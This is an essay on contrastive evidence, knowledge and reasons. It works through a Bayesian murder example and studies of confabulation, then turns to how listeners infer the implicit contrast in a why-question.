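Suppose that exactly one of three people committed a murder: the butler, the cook or the victim's nephew. Before examining the room, the detective gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, which are her *priors*. She then finds a cigar stub by the body. The butler smokes cigars occasionally, the cook hardly ever and the nephew constantly, so she estimates the probability of finding a stub there as 0.2 if the butler did it, 0.1 if the cook did and 0.8 if the nephew did. Statisticians call these *likelihoods*. They needn't add up to 1, because each is the probability of the same evidence on a different assumption.

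To find the new probabilities, she multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides the result by the total, 0.43:

| Suspect | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the stub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (butler) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.43 ≈ 0.23 |
| B (cook) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.43 ≈ 0.02 |
| C (nephew) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.43 ≈ 0.74 |

Somebody asks her, "Was it the butler or the cook?" The stub is twice as probable if the butler did it as if the cook did, so it doubles the odds on the butler against the cook, from 5:1 to 10:1. If the nephew turned out to have been abroad, she would give the butler a probability of 0.91, rather than the 0.83 she would have given him without the stub.

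Somebody else asks, "Was it the butler?" The alternative is now that the cook or the nephew did it. Between them they had a prior of 0.5, so the probability of the stub if the butler is innocent is

(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.66.

The stub is more than three times as likely to be found if the butler is innocent as if he is guilty, when its probability is 0.2. Finding it therefore lowers the odds on his guilt from even to about 3 to 10, which is the probability of 0.23 in the table. So the stub supports the butler's guilt as an answer to "A or B?" but counts against it as an answer to "Was it A?"

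The two-to-one verdict follows from the *law of likelihood*, which Ian Hacking named in 1965. Evidence *E* favours one hypothesis over another if and only if *E* is more probable on the first than on the second:

*E* favours *H*₁ over *H*₂ if and only if P(*E* | *H*₁) > P(*E* | *H*₂).

On many versions, including that of the statistician Richard Royall, the ratio of the two likelihoods also measures how strongly the evidence favours one answer over the other. The priors don't affect this ratio, but they do affect how the stub bears on whether it was the butler, because the 0.66 depends on how suspicious the nephew already was. A detective who had given the cook 0.48 and the nephew only 0.02 would have agreed that the stub favours the butler over the cook by two to one. But for her it would have *raised* the probability of the butler's guilt, from 0.5 to 0.61.

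*Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) objects to the law by raising the problem of maximally likely alternatives. After seeing the evidence, we can always make up a hypothesis on which it was bound to occur, for instance that a stranger broke in determined to kill the victim and leave exactly this stub. The stranger's likelihood is 1, so by the law the stub favours him over the nephew. A defender can reply that the stranger hypothesis was very improbable beforehand and still is. This is a good reply if the law is meant only to compare two hypotheses on one piece of evidence, but then the law isn't enough for the detective to decide whom to arrest.

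Branden Fitelson also criticises accounts of this kind, according to a review of *Contrastivism in Philosophy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In his best-known example, a card drawn at random turns out to be a spade. A spade was certain if the card is the ace of spades, but had only an even chance if the card is black. By the law, the evidence favours the ace of spades over a black card, although it *proves* that the card is black. But "Is it the ace of spades or is it black?" is a peculiar question, since both can be true. If we apply the law only to answers that exclude each other, as the three suspects do, the example no longer counts against it. In *Contrastive Confirmation*, Chandler (2013) prefers the law to three other probabilistic accounts of contrastive support.

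### Knowing that it was Mary rather than Peter

Most epistemologists treat knowledge as a relation between a person and a proposition. Schaffer (2004), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism*, argues that the relation also includes a contrast, so that a person always knows that *p* *rather than* *q*. In one of his cases, Holmes has found Mary's fingerprints at the scene of a theft but hasn't checked whether the stolen item was a bicycle. Holmes knows that Mary rather than Peter stole the bicycle, but he doesn't know that Mary stole the bicycle rather than the wagon. His evidence and the proposition that Mary stole the bicycle are the same in both cases.

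In a later version of the theory, the third place is filled by a question, and to know something is to know it as the true answer to that question. *Knowing the Answer* (Schaffer 2007) argues for this using pairs of questions that share a true answer. Suppose George W. Bush is on television. "Is it Bush or Janet Jackson?" and "Is it Bush or Will Ferrell?" then have the same true answer. Almost everybody can answer the first question, but Ferrell is a comedian who impersonates Bush, and if the impersonation is good enough, perhaps only Laura Bush can answer the second. This could not happen if knowing the answer to a question were just knowing the proposition that answers it. Exam writers rely on this difference when they make a multiple-choice question harder by changing only the wrong options.

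One objection is that an ordinary viewer does know whether it is Bush or Ferrell, and that saying so would be true but misleading, because listeners would assume she could rule Ferrell out. Schaffer replies that speakers can normally cancel a misleading suggestion, but the viewer can't cancel this one. It would be absurd for her to say that she knows whether it is Bush or Ferrell but has no evidence that it isn't Ferrell. John Hawthorne suggested instead that a question can give a listener new evidence, since she may infer that the possibilities it leaves out can be ruled out. That may happen sometimes, but Schaffer points out that we also judge what people know before we ask them anything, for example when deciding whom to email.

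He applies the same idea to scepticism. G. E. Moore knows that he has hands rather than stumps, but not that he has hands rather than being a brain in a vat with images of hands. So common sense and the sceptic can both be right, although a sceptic may feel she has won the argument that mattered to her.

Schaffer and Knobe (2010) take their experimental results to support a contrastive view of knowledge. The results are evidence about when people are willing to *say* that somebody knows something, so a philosopher who thinks knowledge relates only a person and a proposition can accept them and explain them another way. In *The contrast-sensitivity of knowledge ascriptions*, Schaffer considers and rejects the three main attempts to do so.

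### Reasons for one option out of a set

In *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, Snedegar (2013) defends a similar view of reasons for action, using an example from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. If today is Julia's birthday, that is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not rather than a lemon cake. Snedegar holds that a fact is a reason for an action only relative to a set of alternatives, which needn't include everything you could do.

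The alternatives can also narrow as you make up your mind. Snedegar (2019), in *Deliberation, reasons, and alternatives*, argues that once you have settled part of a plan, whether it makes sense to use a consideration as a premise can depend on which question you are deliberating about. Julia's birthday is a sensible premise when you are deciding whether to bake her a cake, but it no longer helps once you have decided to bake one and are choosing which kind.

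Letting each set of alternatives have its own reasons creates a problem. Suppose you want to get in shape, and the value of exertion is a reason to jog to the café rather than walk, and to walk rather than drive. It should then also be a reason to jog rather than drive, but nothing so far guarantees that. Deliberating would also be hard, because you might have to start again each time an option appeared or dropped out.

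Snedegar's solution relies on *objectives*, a term he uses for whatever reasons help to promote, such as satisfying a desire or realising a value. Each objective ranks actions by how well they promote it. He then defines the two kinds of reason relative to a set *Q*:

- A fact is a reason *for* an action out of *Q* if and only if, for some objective, it explains why that action promotes the objective better than *every* other option in *Q*.
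- A fact is a reason *against* an action out of *Q* if and only if, for some objective, it explains why *some* other option in *Q* promotes the objective better.

Adding or removing options doesn't change how the others rank, which keeps reasons from shifting arbitrarily. If jogging does more for your fitness than walking, and walking does more than driving, then jogging does more than driving. If Bill's high blood pressure is a reason to order the fish when the choices are fish, pork and beef, it is still a reason to order the fish when the kitchen runs out of pork. If it is a reason against the beef, it is still one when salad is added to the choices.

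We can also sometimes group options together without losing a reason. Having no holiday left is a reason to go to work out of the set {go to work, stay home to clean, stay home to watch television}. It is therefore also a reason to go to work out of the simpler set {go to work, stay home}. To draw this conclusion, Snedegar needs the further assumption that doing "one or the other" of two actions can't promote an objective better than either action would, or worse than either would.

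(In all these cases the circumstances stay the same and only the comparison changes. If a third colour in front of you makes one colour look brighter than another, taking the third colour away may change your reasons. Merely leaving it off the list of colours you might choose does not.)

Under the definitions, a reason *for* an option can disappear when a better or equally good option is added, and a reason *against* an option can disappear when the option that beat it is removed. Suppose the bank's objective is to follow its lending rules, which permit a small loan to someone with Mira's income. If the bank can only refuse or lend the full amount, her income is a reason to refuse. If it can also lend less, her income is still a reason against lending the full amount, but it is no longer a reason to refuse, since lending less follows the rules equally well.

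Snedegar admits that his treatment of ties is a bit counterintuitive, because the income might seem to be a reason for both permitted options. He replies that it is still a reason for each of them rather than the full loan. It is also a reason for "refuse or lend less" if we treat that as a single option. This seems the right result for Mira. The officer can truthfully say that her income counts against the full loan, but he needs another reason for refusing to lend her anything.

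Some people will still want to know what we have reason to do, apart from any particular set of alternatives. Snedegar suggests that certain reasons, perhaps moral ones, may be relative to special sets of alternatives, such as all the agent's options, divided wherever they differ morally. Such a set would distinguish running to save a drowning child from standing on the shore, but not starting with the left foot from starting with the right.

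### Is it only our talk that is contrastive?

A critic can accept every judgment about these cases and still deny that support is a three-place relation. On this view, evidence either supports a hypothesis or doesn't, and "supports A rather than B" is a convenient way to describe facts about two-place support. Snedegar defends his own thesis partly as a claim about language. In *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons*, he argues that the word "reason" expresses a relation with a place for alternatives. He says there is more than one way to develop this idea, and calls the first "shallow" contrastivism.

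The obvious translation of "supports A rather than B" is "supports A more than B". Snedegar calls a similar proposal about reasons ad hoc, because elsewhere "rather than" means something like "and not", never "more than". The three suspects raise another difficulty. The stub supports neither the butler's guilt nor the cook's, since both become less probable. The translation therefore has to be that the stub counts *less heavily against* the butler, and whether this is true depends on how we measure it:

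- By subtraction, the butler loses 0.27 and the cook only 0.08, so the stub counts more heavily against the butler, and the translation gives the wrong answer.
- By division, the butler keeps about 47% of his prior probability and the cook 23%. The first figure is twice the second, which matches the law of likelihood exactly.

A two-place theorist can reach the contrastivist's verdict if she measures support as a ratio. But she would need an independent argument for that measure, or she will seem to have chosen it because it gives that verdict.

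A simpler approach is to treat the contrast as an assumption. *Given that it was the butler or the cook*, the stub supports the butler's guilt, raising its probability from 0.83 to 0.91. This gives the right result in the example and uses only ordinary conditional probability. The same approach may work for knowledge. Gilbert Harman and Brett Sherman proposed that knowledge claims rest on assumptions outside the knowledge relation, so Holmes might know that Mary stole the bicycle, *assuming* that either she or Peter did. *Reducing Contrastive Knowledge* argues that in a suitable logic of questions, Schaffer's three-place knowledge reduces to the ordinary two-place kind. Schaffer doubts that an assumption outside the relation achieves anything that a contrast inside it couldn't.

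Contrastivists can translate in the other direction, treating "the stub supports A" as short for "the stub supports A rather than not-A". An example from Snedegar shows why they might prefer this. He wants Thai food, and the probabilities that he will go to Thai Patio, Spicy Thai BBQ and Zankou Chicken are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. His chances of getting Thai food at the three places are 0.9, 0.2 and 0. If he doesn't go to Spicy Thai BBQ, his chance of Thai food is (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.7, or about 0.77. On a theory that compares going there only with not going there, his desire gives him no reason to go, though it clearly gives him a reason to go there rather than to Zankou Chicken. Like the butler, Spicy Thai BBQ does better than one alternative but much worse than the alternatives taken together.

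The numerical example doesn't show which relation is more basic, since each side can reproduce the other's figures. Contrastivists can point out that detectives who disagree about the nephew can still agree that the stub favours the butler over the cook by two to one, while their opponents can point out that a detective who has to arrest somebody can't ignore the man who probably did it. But both sides must reject a prosecutor's unqualified claim that the stub points to the butler, unless he has already ruled out the nephew. Leaving the nephew out turns evidence against the butler into evidence for his guilt, even though it doesn't change any of the likelihoods and can't make the stub favour the cook over the butler.

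### Having a reason without using it

Suppose the officer goes through fifteen years of Mira's rent receipts to check her address. If you asked him, he would say she has always paid on time. An hour later he considers whether she will repay the loan, and looks only at her payslip. He doesn't think of the receipts, though he hasn't forgotten them or decided that they are irrelevant. They bear on whether she will repay, even if they don't settle it.

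The classical model of belief does not allow for this sort of lapse. It represents a person's beliefs as the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which everything she believes is true, and it counts her as believing whatever holds in all of them. She therefore believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, however remote, which philosophers call the problem of *logical omniscience*. If people always acted on what they believed in this sense, working out the consequences would also be pointless, because they would already be acting on them.

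Yalcin (2018), in *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, treats belief as relative to questions. A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each answer. As Möller Kalpak describes the account, beliefs are also *fragmented*, meaning that they are stored in separate subsystems that needn't agree or be available at the same time. In Robert Stalnaker's example, William III believed that England could avoid a war with France. It follows that England could avoid a *nuclear* war with France, but it would be strange to credit a seventeenth-century king with that belief. On Yalcin's account, William had an answer to whether there would be a war, but he had never divided up the possibilities in a way that would let him ask about a nuclear one.

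On Daniel Hoek's (2022) account of action, choices present us with questions, and our beliefs guide a choice by answering them. This fits the officer, who knows about the rent as an answer to a question about Mira's past but hasn't connected that question to the one the loan presents, which is about her future. Sending him the receipts again probably wouldn't help Mira, since he has already read them. She would do better to ask him what they show about whether she will repay.

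Asking the right question isn't always enough. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, agree that the question-sensitive approach avoids some forms of logical omniscience but argue that it runs into similar ones. In the case of the three suspects, somebody who knows all the priors and likelihoods and hears the question "How probable is it that the butler did it?" may still not know the answer until she has done the calculation. Kipper (2024), in *Idle Questions*, raises a similar objection to Hoek's account and adds that the account ties belief too rigidly to action.

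Ben Holguín takes the idea further and argues that to think something is to guess that it answers the question at hand. After finding the stub, the detective might think that it was the butler when someone asks whether the butler or the cook did it, and that it was the nephew when someone asks who did it. She hasn't changed her mind, and her probabilities are the same. But anyone who repeats her first answer without the question will misreport what she thinks about the murder.

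The officer's lapse is also easy to misreport. If Mira asks why her rent record didn't count in her favour, the true answer is that he never considered it when deciding about the loan. He may find it more comfortable to say that a rent record is a poor guide to loan repayment.

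## The reason given and the reason acted on

If a rent record is a poor guide to loan repayment, the officer can cite that to show he was right to leave Mira's out, but it is still a false answer to why he left it out. He may not notice the difference.

### Anscombe's "Why?"

We usually find out why somebody did something by asking them, and we expect them to know. Elizabeth Anscombe built her account of action around this expectation in *Intention* (1957). She held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which an answer gives the agent's reason for acting.

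Sometimes the question "Why?" doesn't apply. If you ask the officer why he is tapping his pen, he may say that he hadn't realised he was. "No particular reason" does answer the question, much as "none" answers the question of how much money you have in your pocket. Whether the question applies also depends on how we describe the action. The officer may know that he is refusing an applicant without knowing that she is his manager's niece. We can then ask his reason for refusing the applicant, but he has no reason for refusing his manager's niece.

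Anscombe thought agents know what they are doing without observing themselves. The officer doesn't have to watch his hand sign the form to know he is refusing Mira, and he doesn't normally work out his reason from his behaviour, as a colleague might. But not everything people can report this way is a reason. In one of her examples, someone knocks a cup off a table because he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. He knows at once what made him jump, but the face wasn't his reason for knocking over the cup.

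Other replies are harder to classify. If someone asks Hieronymi why she is breaking eggs, she might say she is making an omelette. The reply makes sense of what she is doing, but she doubts that it gives her reason for breaking the eggs, since she is already making the omelette in breaking them.

### Davidson's "because"

Hieronymi has some sympathy for the view that explaining an action just means showing what counted in favour of it from the agent's point of view. On this view, we can say that Erin left because the meeting was over, even though it wasn't, since we are describing how things looked to her.

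Davidson objected in 1963 that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it *because* of that reason. Perhaps Erin's parking was also about to run out. She knew this and would have considered it a good reason to leave, but she wasn't thinking about it when she left. Leaving made sense given the parking, but the parking doesn't explain why she left. Davidson thought that the reason must also cause the action, although his own example of the climber shows that not just any causal connection is enough.

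Some philosophers deny that reasons cause actions, so Neta, in *Basing is Conjuring*, restates Davidson's insight without mentioning causes: a reason for which you act is always a reason why you act. Even on this weaker claim, the officer can be wrong about his own reason. He doesn't consult evidence about himself before he tells Mira that he refused her because of her income. But if he has just lent to ten people who earn less than she does, other people have evidence that her income wasn't the reason.

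### What a belief rests on

Neta draws the same distinction for beliefs. So-Hyun sees a hairless dog, and her friend Adede calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun recalls that most dogs with that look are Chinese Cresteds and concludes that this is one. She doesn't trust Adede about dogs, although Adede is reliable and So-Hyun has evidence of this.

Adede's remark is therefore a good reason for So-Hyun to believe that the dog is a Chinese Crested. It also helps explain why she believes it, since she noticed the dog and recalled the breed only because Adede spoke. But the reason *for which* she believes it is what she remembers about the breed, not the remark. Epistemologists call the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the *basing relation*.

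The example shows that we can't identify the basis of a belief just by finding out what the person needed in order to form it. So-Hyun wouldn't have formed her belief without Adede's remark, but she doesn't base it on the remark.

A more promising test is to ask which discoveries would undermine the belief. If So-Hyun learns that Chinese Cresteds don't usually look like this dog, her belief is no longer justified, but if she learns that she misheard Adede, it is as justified as before. Neta thinks this test mostly gives the right results but gets the explanation backwards. Losing the first reason damages the belief *because* the belief rests on it. He adds that the test doesn't explain one kind of damage. An eminent statistician might convince So-Hyun that her evidence, though all true, doesn't support her conclusion. He calls this "side defeat", because it undermines the link between the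 reason and the belief.

To apply the test to the officer, suppose he believes that Mira will default and gives her income as his reason. He then learns that he was reading somebody else's payslip. If he is still just as sure, his belief probably didn't rest on her income, though he may just be stubborn.

### The stockings

Psychologists have tried to find out how often people get their own reasons wrong. In the most famous study, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and then why they had chosen it. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked whether position might have affected them, virtually everyone denied it.

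*Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (Strijbos and de Bruin, 2015) reports that the shoppers mentioned features such as the knit, sheerness and elasticity. The question was why they had chosen the pair, but their answers address what makes it the best. Its position couldn't have answered that, because nobody thinks stockings on the right are better made.

The shoppers' reasons were bad justifications for their choice as well as bad explanations of it. Because the pairs were identical, a fine knit was a reason to think the chosen pair was good, but not that it was better than the other three.

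The study also doesn't show that any particular shopper was wrong about her reason. Some people would presumably have picked the right-most pair wherever they had started. Even a shopper whom the position did affect may have been partly right. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have held off choosing the stockings they saw first out of a habit of shopping around. If so, perhaps a shopper reached the last pair, thought its knit was finer, and chose it for that reason. The position would then explain why she judged the knit as she did, much as Adede's remark explains why So-Hyun noticed the dog. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related complaint that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, when only the process is a proper target for introspection.

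Some other experiments are harder to explain away. In one, Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and half saw him being cold. The students who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms more, and insisted that these had made them dislike him. But his accent and appearance were the same in both versions, so disliking him seems to have made them dislike those traits.

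Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by relying on general theories about what tends to influence people. To test whether readers can tell what affected them, they gave 152 students a harrowing scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run*, leaving out certain passages for some of them. Removing a description of a baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted nearly the same effect. So the readers seem to have known no more about what moved them than people who were guessing.

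Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of a related study found evidence that people did have some access to these processes. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong in general.

### Choosing one face and defending another

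Hall, Johansson and colleagues wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that the 1977 paper was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. They hoped their own experiments would provide one.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original experiment, in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

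Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The detection rate was still no more than 26% after including participants who said in a later interview that they had noticed something. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the faces were less similar. Johansson told BPS Research Digest that the interviews ruled out that people had noticed but were afraid to say so.

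"Why did you choose her?" presupposes that the participant did choose her. After a swap this was false, and the right reply was "I didn't." Most participants instead described the face in their hand. A man who had chosen a blonde woman but was handed a photo of a dark-haired one might say he chose her for her dark hair. This can't be why he chose the blonde woman, but it may be a good answer to "What do you like about this face?"

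Other answers were less clearly wrong. Some people made comments about noses or personalities that could have applied to either woman, and these may have reflected what they liked about the face they originally chose. A few gave reasons that fitted only the original, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn-looking woman. The experiment therefore shows that some people gave false reasons, but not that everyone who missed a swap did.

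Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between the reasons people gave after a swap and the reasons they gave for choices they had really made. Sounding sincere is therefore little help in telling the two apart. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical" interpretation, on which even ordinary reasons are suspect and confabulation is the norm, but this doesn't follow. A false memory can sound just like a true one, and we don't conclude from this that people never remember anything.

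Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) later reported the opposite mistake in *The right face at the wrong place*. People confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement. It seems we don't always look at the outcome to check whether we got what we chose.

### A reason at the photocopier

Unlike the other two studies, the photocopier study concerns people who hear a reason rather than give one. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a university copier. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter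 had more.

| What the experimenter added | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script, agreeing to a small favour when given any reason, without attending to what the reason was. For large favours, the empty reason had no effect, presumably because people started paying attention to it. The real reason seemed to help, but the difference wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard.

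The person at the copier had to decide whether to let the experimenter go first. The empty reason, having to make copies, explained only why the experimenter wanted the copier, which was obvious and which nobody had asked. Being in a rush, by contrast, bears on whether the experimenter should go first.

Popular accounts often present this as a general truth about the word "because", but the groups were small for such a broad claim. The difference between no reason and an empty reason is five people out of fifteen. The paper's significant result comes from comparing the group that heard no reason with both of the groups that heard one. For the first two groups in the table alone, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. One of the two experimenters also knew the study's hypothesis.

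A partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), reported three more studies at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter gave one kind of reason than another, which suggests that at least some of them were listening to the reason itself. An empty "because" may also just make a request sound more polite, and politeness may be enough when the favour is almost no trouble.

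### Two readings of confabulation

Neurologists first used the word "confabulation" for the false memories that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe form of amnesia, report without meaning to deceive. Strijbos and de Bruin start from a broader definition by Max Coltheart and Martha Turner. On this definition, a person confabulates if she doesn't know the answer to a question, often about why she did or believes something, but sincerely gives an answer instead of saying she doesn't know.

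Whether the shoppers confabulated therefore depends on which question they were answering. Nisbett and Wilson assume that the question was about causes, and that the shoppers got the causes wrong. But "Why did you choose that pair?" can also be a request to justify the choice, and perhaps the shoppers heard it that way. They had just judged quality for someone who seemed to be running a consumer survey, so it would be natural to defend their judgment.

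Strijbos and de Bruin discuss an idea of Richard Moran's that makes this more plausible. Moran holds that, from the first-person point of view, I treat the question of whether I believe something as the question of whether it is true. Likewise, a shopper explaining why she thinks this pair of stockings is the best will probably examine the stockings rather than her own mind. If she said "because it was on the right", she would sound as if she thought its position made it better.

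The justification reading fits the shoppers' first answers well, but not what they said next. The interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected them, which is hard to interpret as a request for justification, and they said no. The students who watched the cold teacher were also answering an explicit question about influence. So the justification reading can't replace the causal one, although both may be partly right. Perhaps people often begin by defending a choice and then, if pressed, mistake their defence for a report of what caused it.

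One could test this by asking half the shoppers "What makes this pair the best?" and the other half "What led you to pick this pair?" If both groups talked about the knit, the ambiguity of "why" wouldn't explain their answers.

Strijbos and de Bruin give another reason to judge people less harshly when they confabulate. They accept Nisbett and Wilson's explanation for the sake of argument, but point out that we use statements about our minds to make commitments as well as to describe what has already happened, and other people expect us to keep those commitments. If you keep saying that your children matter more than a promotion but keep working late, your spouse will eventually stop believing you.

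Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a version of the stocking study in which the pairs actually differ. A shopper picks a pair because of its position but says she prefers its knit. From then on she buys only stockings with that knit and recommends them to friends. They think she has made her statement true and earned the right to speak for herself on the matter. In a footnote, they even suggest that this might not be confabulation, and that she may truly have chosen the first pair because she favoured the knit.

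The footnote seems to go too far. What she does later can make it true that she prefers the knit, and perhaps even show that she preferred it all along. But if we still assume that the position determined her choice, nothing she buys next year can change what explained it.

When the officer tells Mira that he refused her because her income is below the minimum, he implies that he refuses people with that income. If he lends to somebody with the same income next week and can't point to a relevant difference, he has failed to live up to what he told her, whatever he was thinking when he refused her.

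### Reasons found afterwards

If the officer refused Mira because of her accent and looked for the income figure afterwards, he has given a *rationalisation*, a justification worked out after the decision and presented as the reason for it. Her income doesn't explain why he refused her, but if it was a good reason to refuse her the full loan, it is still a good reason.

Her income could even become the officer's own reason for thinking that he was right to refuse. A person can keep a belief while their reason for it changes. If the officer would now stop believing he was right on learning that he had misread the payslip, then his belief rests on her income, even though her income was never his reason for refusing.

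Mira often has to take the officer's word that the considerations he mentions are the ones that matter, so it makes a difference how he found them. If she can check everything for herself, she hardly needs to care where his reasons came from.

Suppose a careful officer reads each file before he decides. He finds a serious fault in nine out of ten files where refusal is right, and in one out of ten where it isn't. If we know only that he found such a fault, the evidence favours refusal by nine to one. Another officer decides first and then looks for a fault. He finds one in 95% of the files where refusal is right and in 90% of the others. We learn almost nothing from his finding one, because he would probably have found one anyway. The second officer may cite the same fault as the first, and once we have checked it, it counts for just as much. But we should also look through the file for anything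 he left out, such as fifteen years of rent.

This also explains why some reasons that people find after making up their minds are still trustworthy. A mathematician may be sure of a theorem for years before she proves it. The proof isn't why she first believed the theorem, but it is no less convincing, since she couldn't have found a valid proof if the theorem had been false. Someone who has decided to reject a loan application, however, can easily find something wrong with it even if it is a good one.

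There are also questions that a good reason can't answer unless it is the real one. Mira may want to know what she would have to change to get a loan from this officer, and a pay rise won't help if he refused her because of her accent.

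## How people and language models work out which question was asked

Mira writes to the bank, "Why did you refuse me?" She could be asking any of several questions, and the officer has to pick one before he can answer. People make this kind of choice many times a day, mostly without noticing.

### Relevant to what?

The philosopher Paul Grice thought that conversations are usually at least partly cooperative, and that cooperative speakers follow rules he called maxims. These concern how much to say, whether it is true, whether it is relevant and how clearly to put it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, the relevance category contains a single maxim, "Be relevant".

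Listeners make sense of indirect replies by assuming they are relevant. In an example from Davies (2000), someone asks if there is another pint of milk, and the other person replies that he is going to the supermarket in five minutes. If his reply is relevant, there is presumably no milk now but there will be some soon, so he has answered the question without saying yes or no.

Relying on the rule can also mislead listeners. Suppose Mira asks why the bank lent to her brother and not to her, and the officer says that her income is below the minimum. If she assumes that his reply answers her question, she may conclude that her brother earns more than he told her.

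Grice's maxim doesn't specify what a remark has to be relevant to. In *Information structure in discourse*, Roberts (2012) says it is the *question under discussion*. She treats a conversation as a game in which people try to find out how things are. To assert something is to choose among the possible answers to a question. People who accept a question commit themselves to answering it, and they drop it only when they have an answer or it is clear that they can't get one for now. An assertion is relevant if it at least partly answers the question under discussion, and a further question is relevant if it is part of a strategy for answering that one.

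For example, to find out who ate what at breakfast, you might ask what Hilary ate, and to answer that, you might ask whether she ate the bagels and then whether she ate the tofu. Roberts pictures the open questions as a stack with the newest on top. Once you know about the bagels and the tofu, you know what Hilary ate, so that question leaves the stack too, and you can ask what Robin ate.

The links between questions can be less obvious. Suppose we are wondering what kinds of seafood John will eat, and you ask whether he is allergic to clams. Even if he isn't, he might keep kosher and so not eat them. Roberts suggests that your question assumes another that nobody has asked, which is what reasons John would have for not eating clams. We want those reasons only to work out what he will eat, so if we learn that he keeps kosher, we no longer need to know about the allergy.

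Mira may also have a practical aim in asking for reasons, such as deciding whether to apply to another bank. Roberts calls such aims *domain goals* and thinks they usually determine which questions people take up.

Stress also helps listeners work out a question that nobody has asked aloud. If the officer says, "Your *income* is below the minimum," he seems to be explaining which of Mira's figures was too low. If he says, "*Your* income is below the minimum," he seems to be comparing her with somebody else. As a reply about her brother, the second version would be unhelpful and misleading, because it suggests that his income is above the minimum.

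### Recovering the foil in "Why did you refuse her?"

Suppose the branch manager asks the officer, "Why did you refuse her?" According to Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, every why-question has an implicit "rather than". The manager hasn't said what comes after it, so the officer has to work out the foil, the alternative the manager has in mind.

He should first check the question's presupposition, that he was the one who refused Mira. If he was, he can find possible foils by changing one part of the question at a time. He could have approved the loan, offered a smaller one or asked for more documents instead of refusing her. He could have refused her brother instead. Somebody more senior could have made the decision.

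Now he can rule some of these out. If the manager doesn't know that Mira has a brother, she isn't asking about him. If she stressed "her", she is probably comparing Mira with another applicant, and if she stressed "you", she may have expected him to leave the decision to someone else.

The manager's expectations also matter when she didn't stress any word. A manager who set up the bank's small loans will be surprised that Mira didn't get one, while a manager who has just read about Mira's fifteen years of paid rent may be surprised that she didn't get the full amount. It also helps to know what the manager wants the answer for. A manager about to phone Mira needs something to tell her, while one reviewing the officer's work may be more interested in how he treats different applicants.

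If he still has two candidate questions, he can ask, "Do you mean rather than lending her less?" Or he can put the contrast into his answer, so the manager will notice if he guessed wrong.

A simpler method is to always use the event not happening as the foil. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) gives the example of a car that took road A. The foil is that it didn't take road A, so if every other route would have been slower, the explanation is that the car took road A to save time. This foil is a reasonable guess when there are no other clues. But if the manager stressed "her", the officer would be ignoring his best clue by using this method.

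### Guessing the foil in an experiment

In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested which of these clues people use. They wrote five short scenarios, each in three versions, and recruited 200 people in the United States. In one scenario, Sally opens a window in a hot room, and someone asks why she did.

About fifty people read the question and chose which of three possible contrasts the questioner meant. Three other groups never saw the question. One read the scenario without its ending and chose what could happen next. Another learned that Sally opened the window and chose the alternative closest to what happened. The last group also learned this, but chose what could have happened *instead*, which Besch and Gerstenberg call *hindsight expectation*.

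Hindsight expectation correlated most strongly with the foils that people chose, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand.

One version of the window scenario suggests why hindsight might matter. Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning works well, and opening the window doesn't help much. Before anything happens, you might expect Frank to do something about the heat. Once you learn that Sally opened the window, you might infer that she is hot too, or wants to do Frank a favour. You would then naturally ask why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

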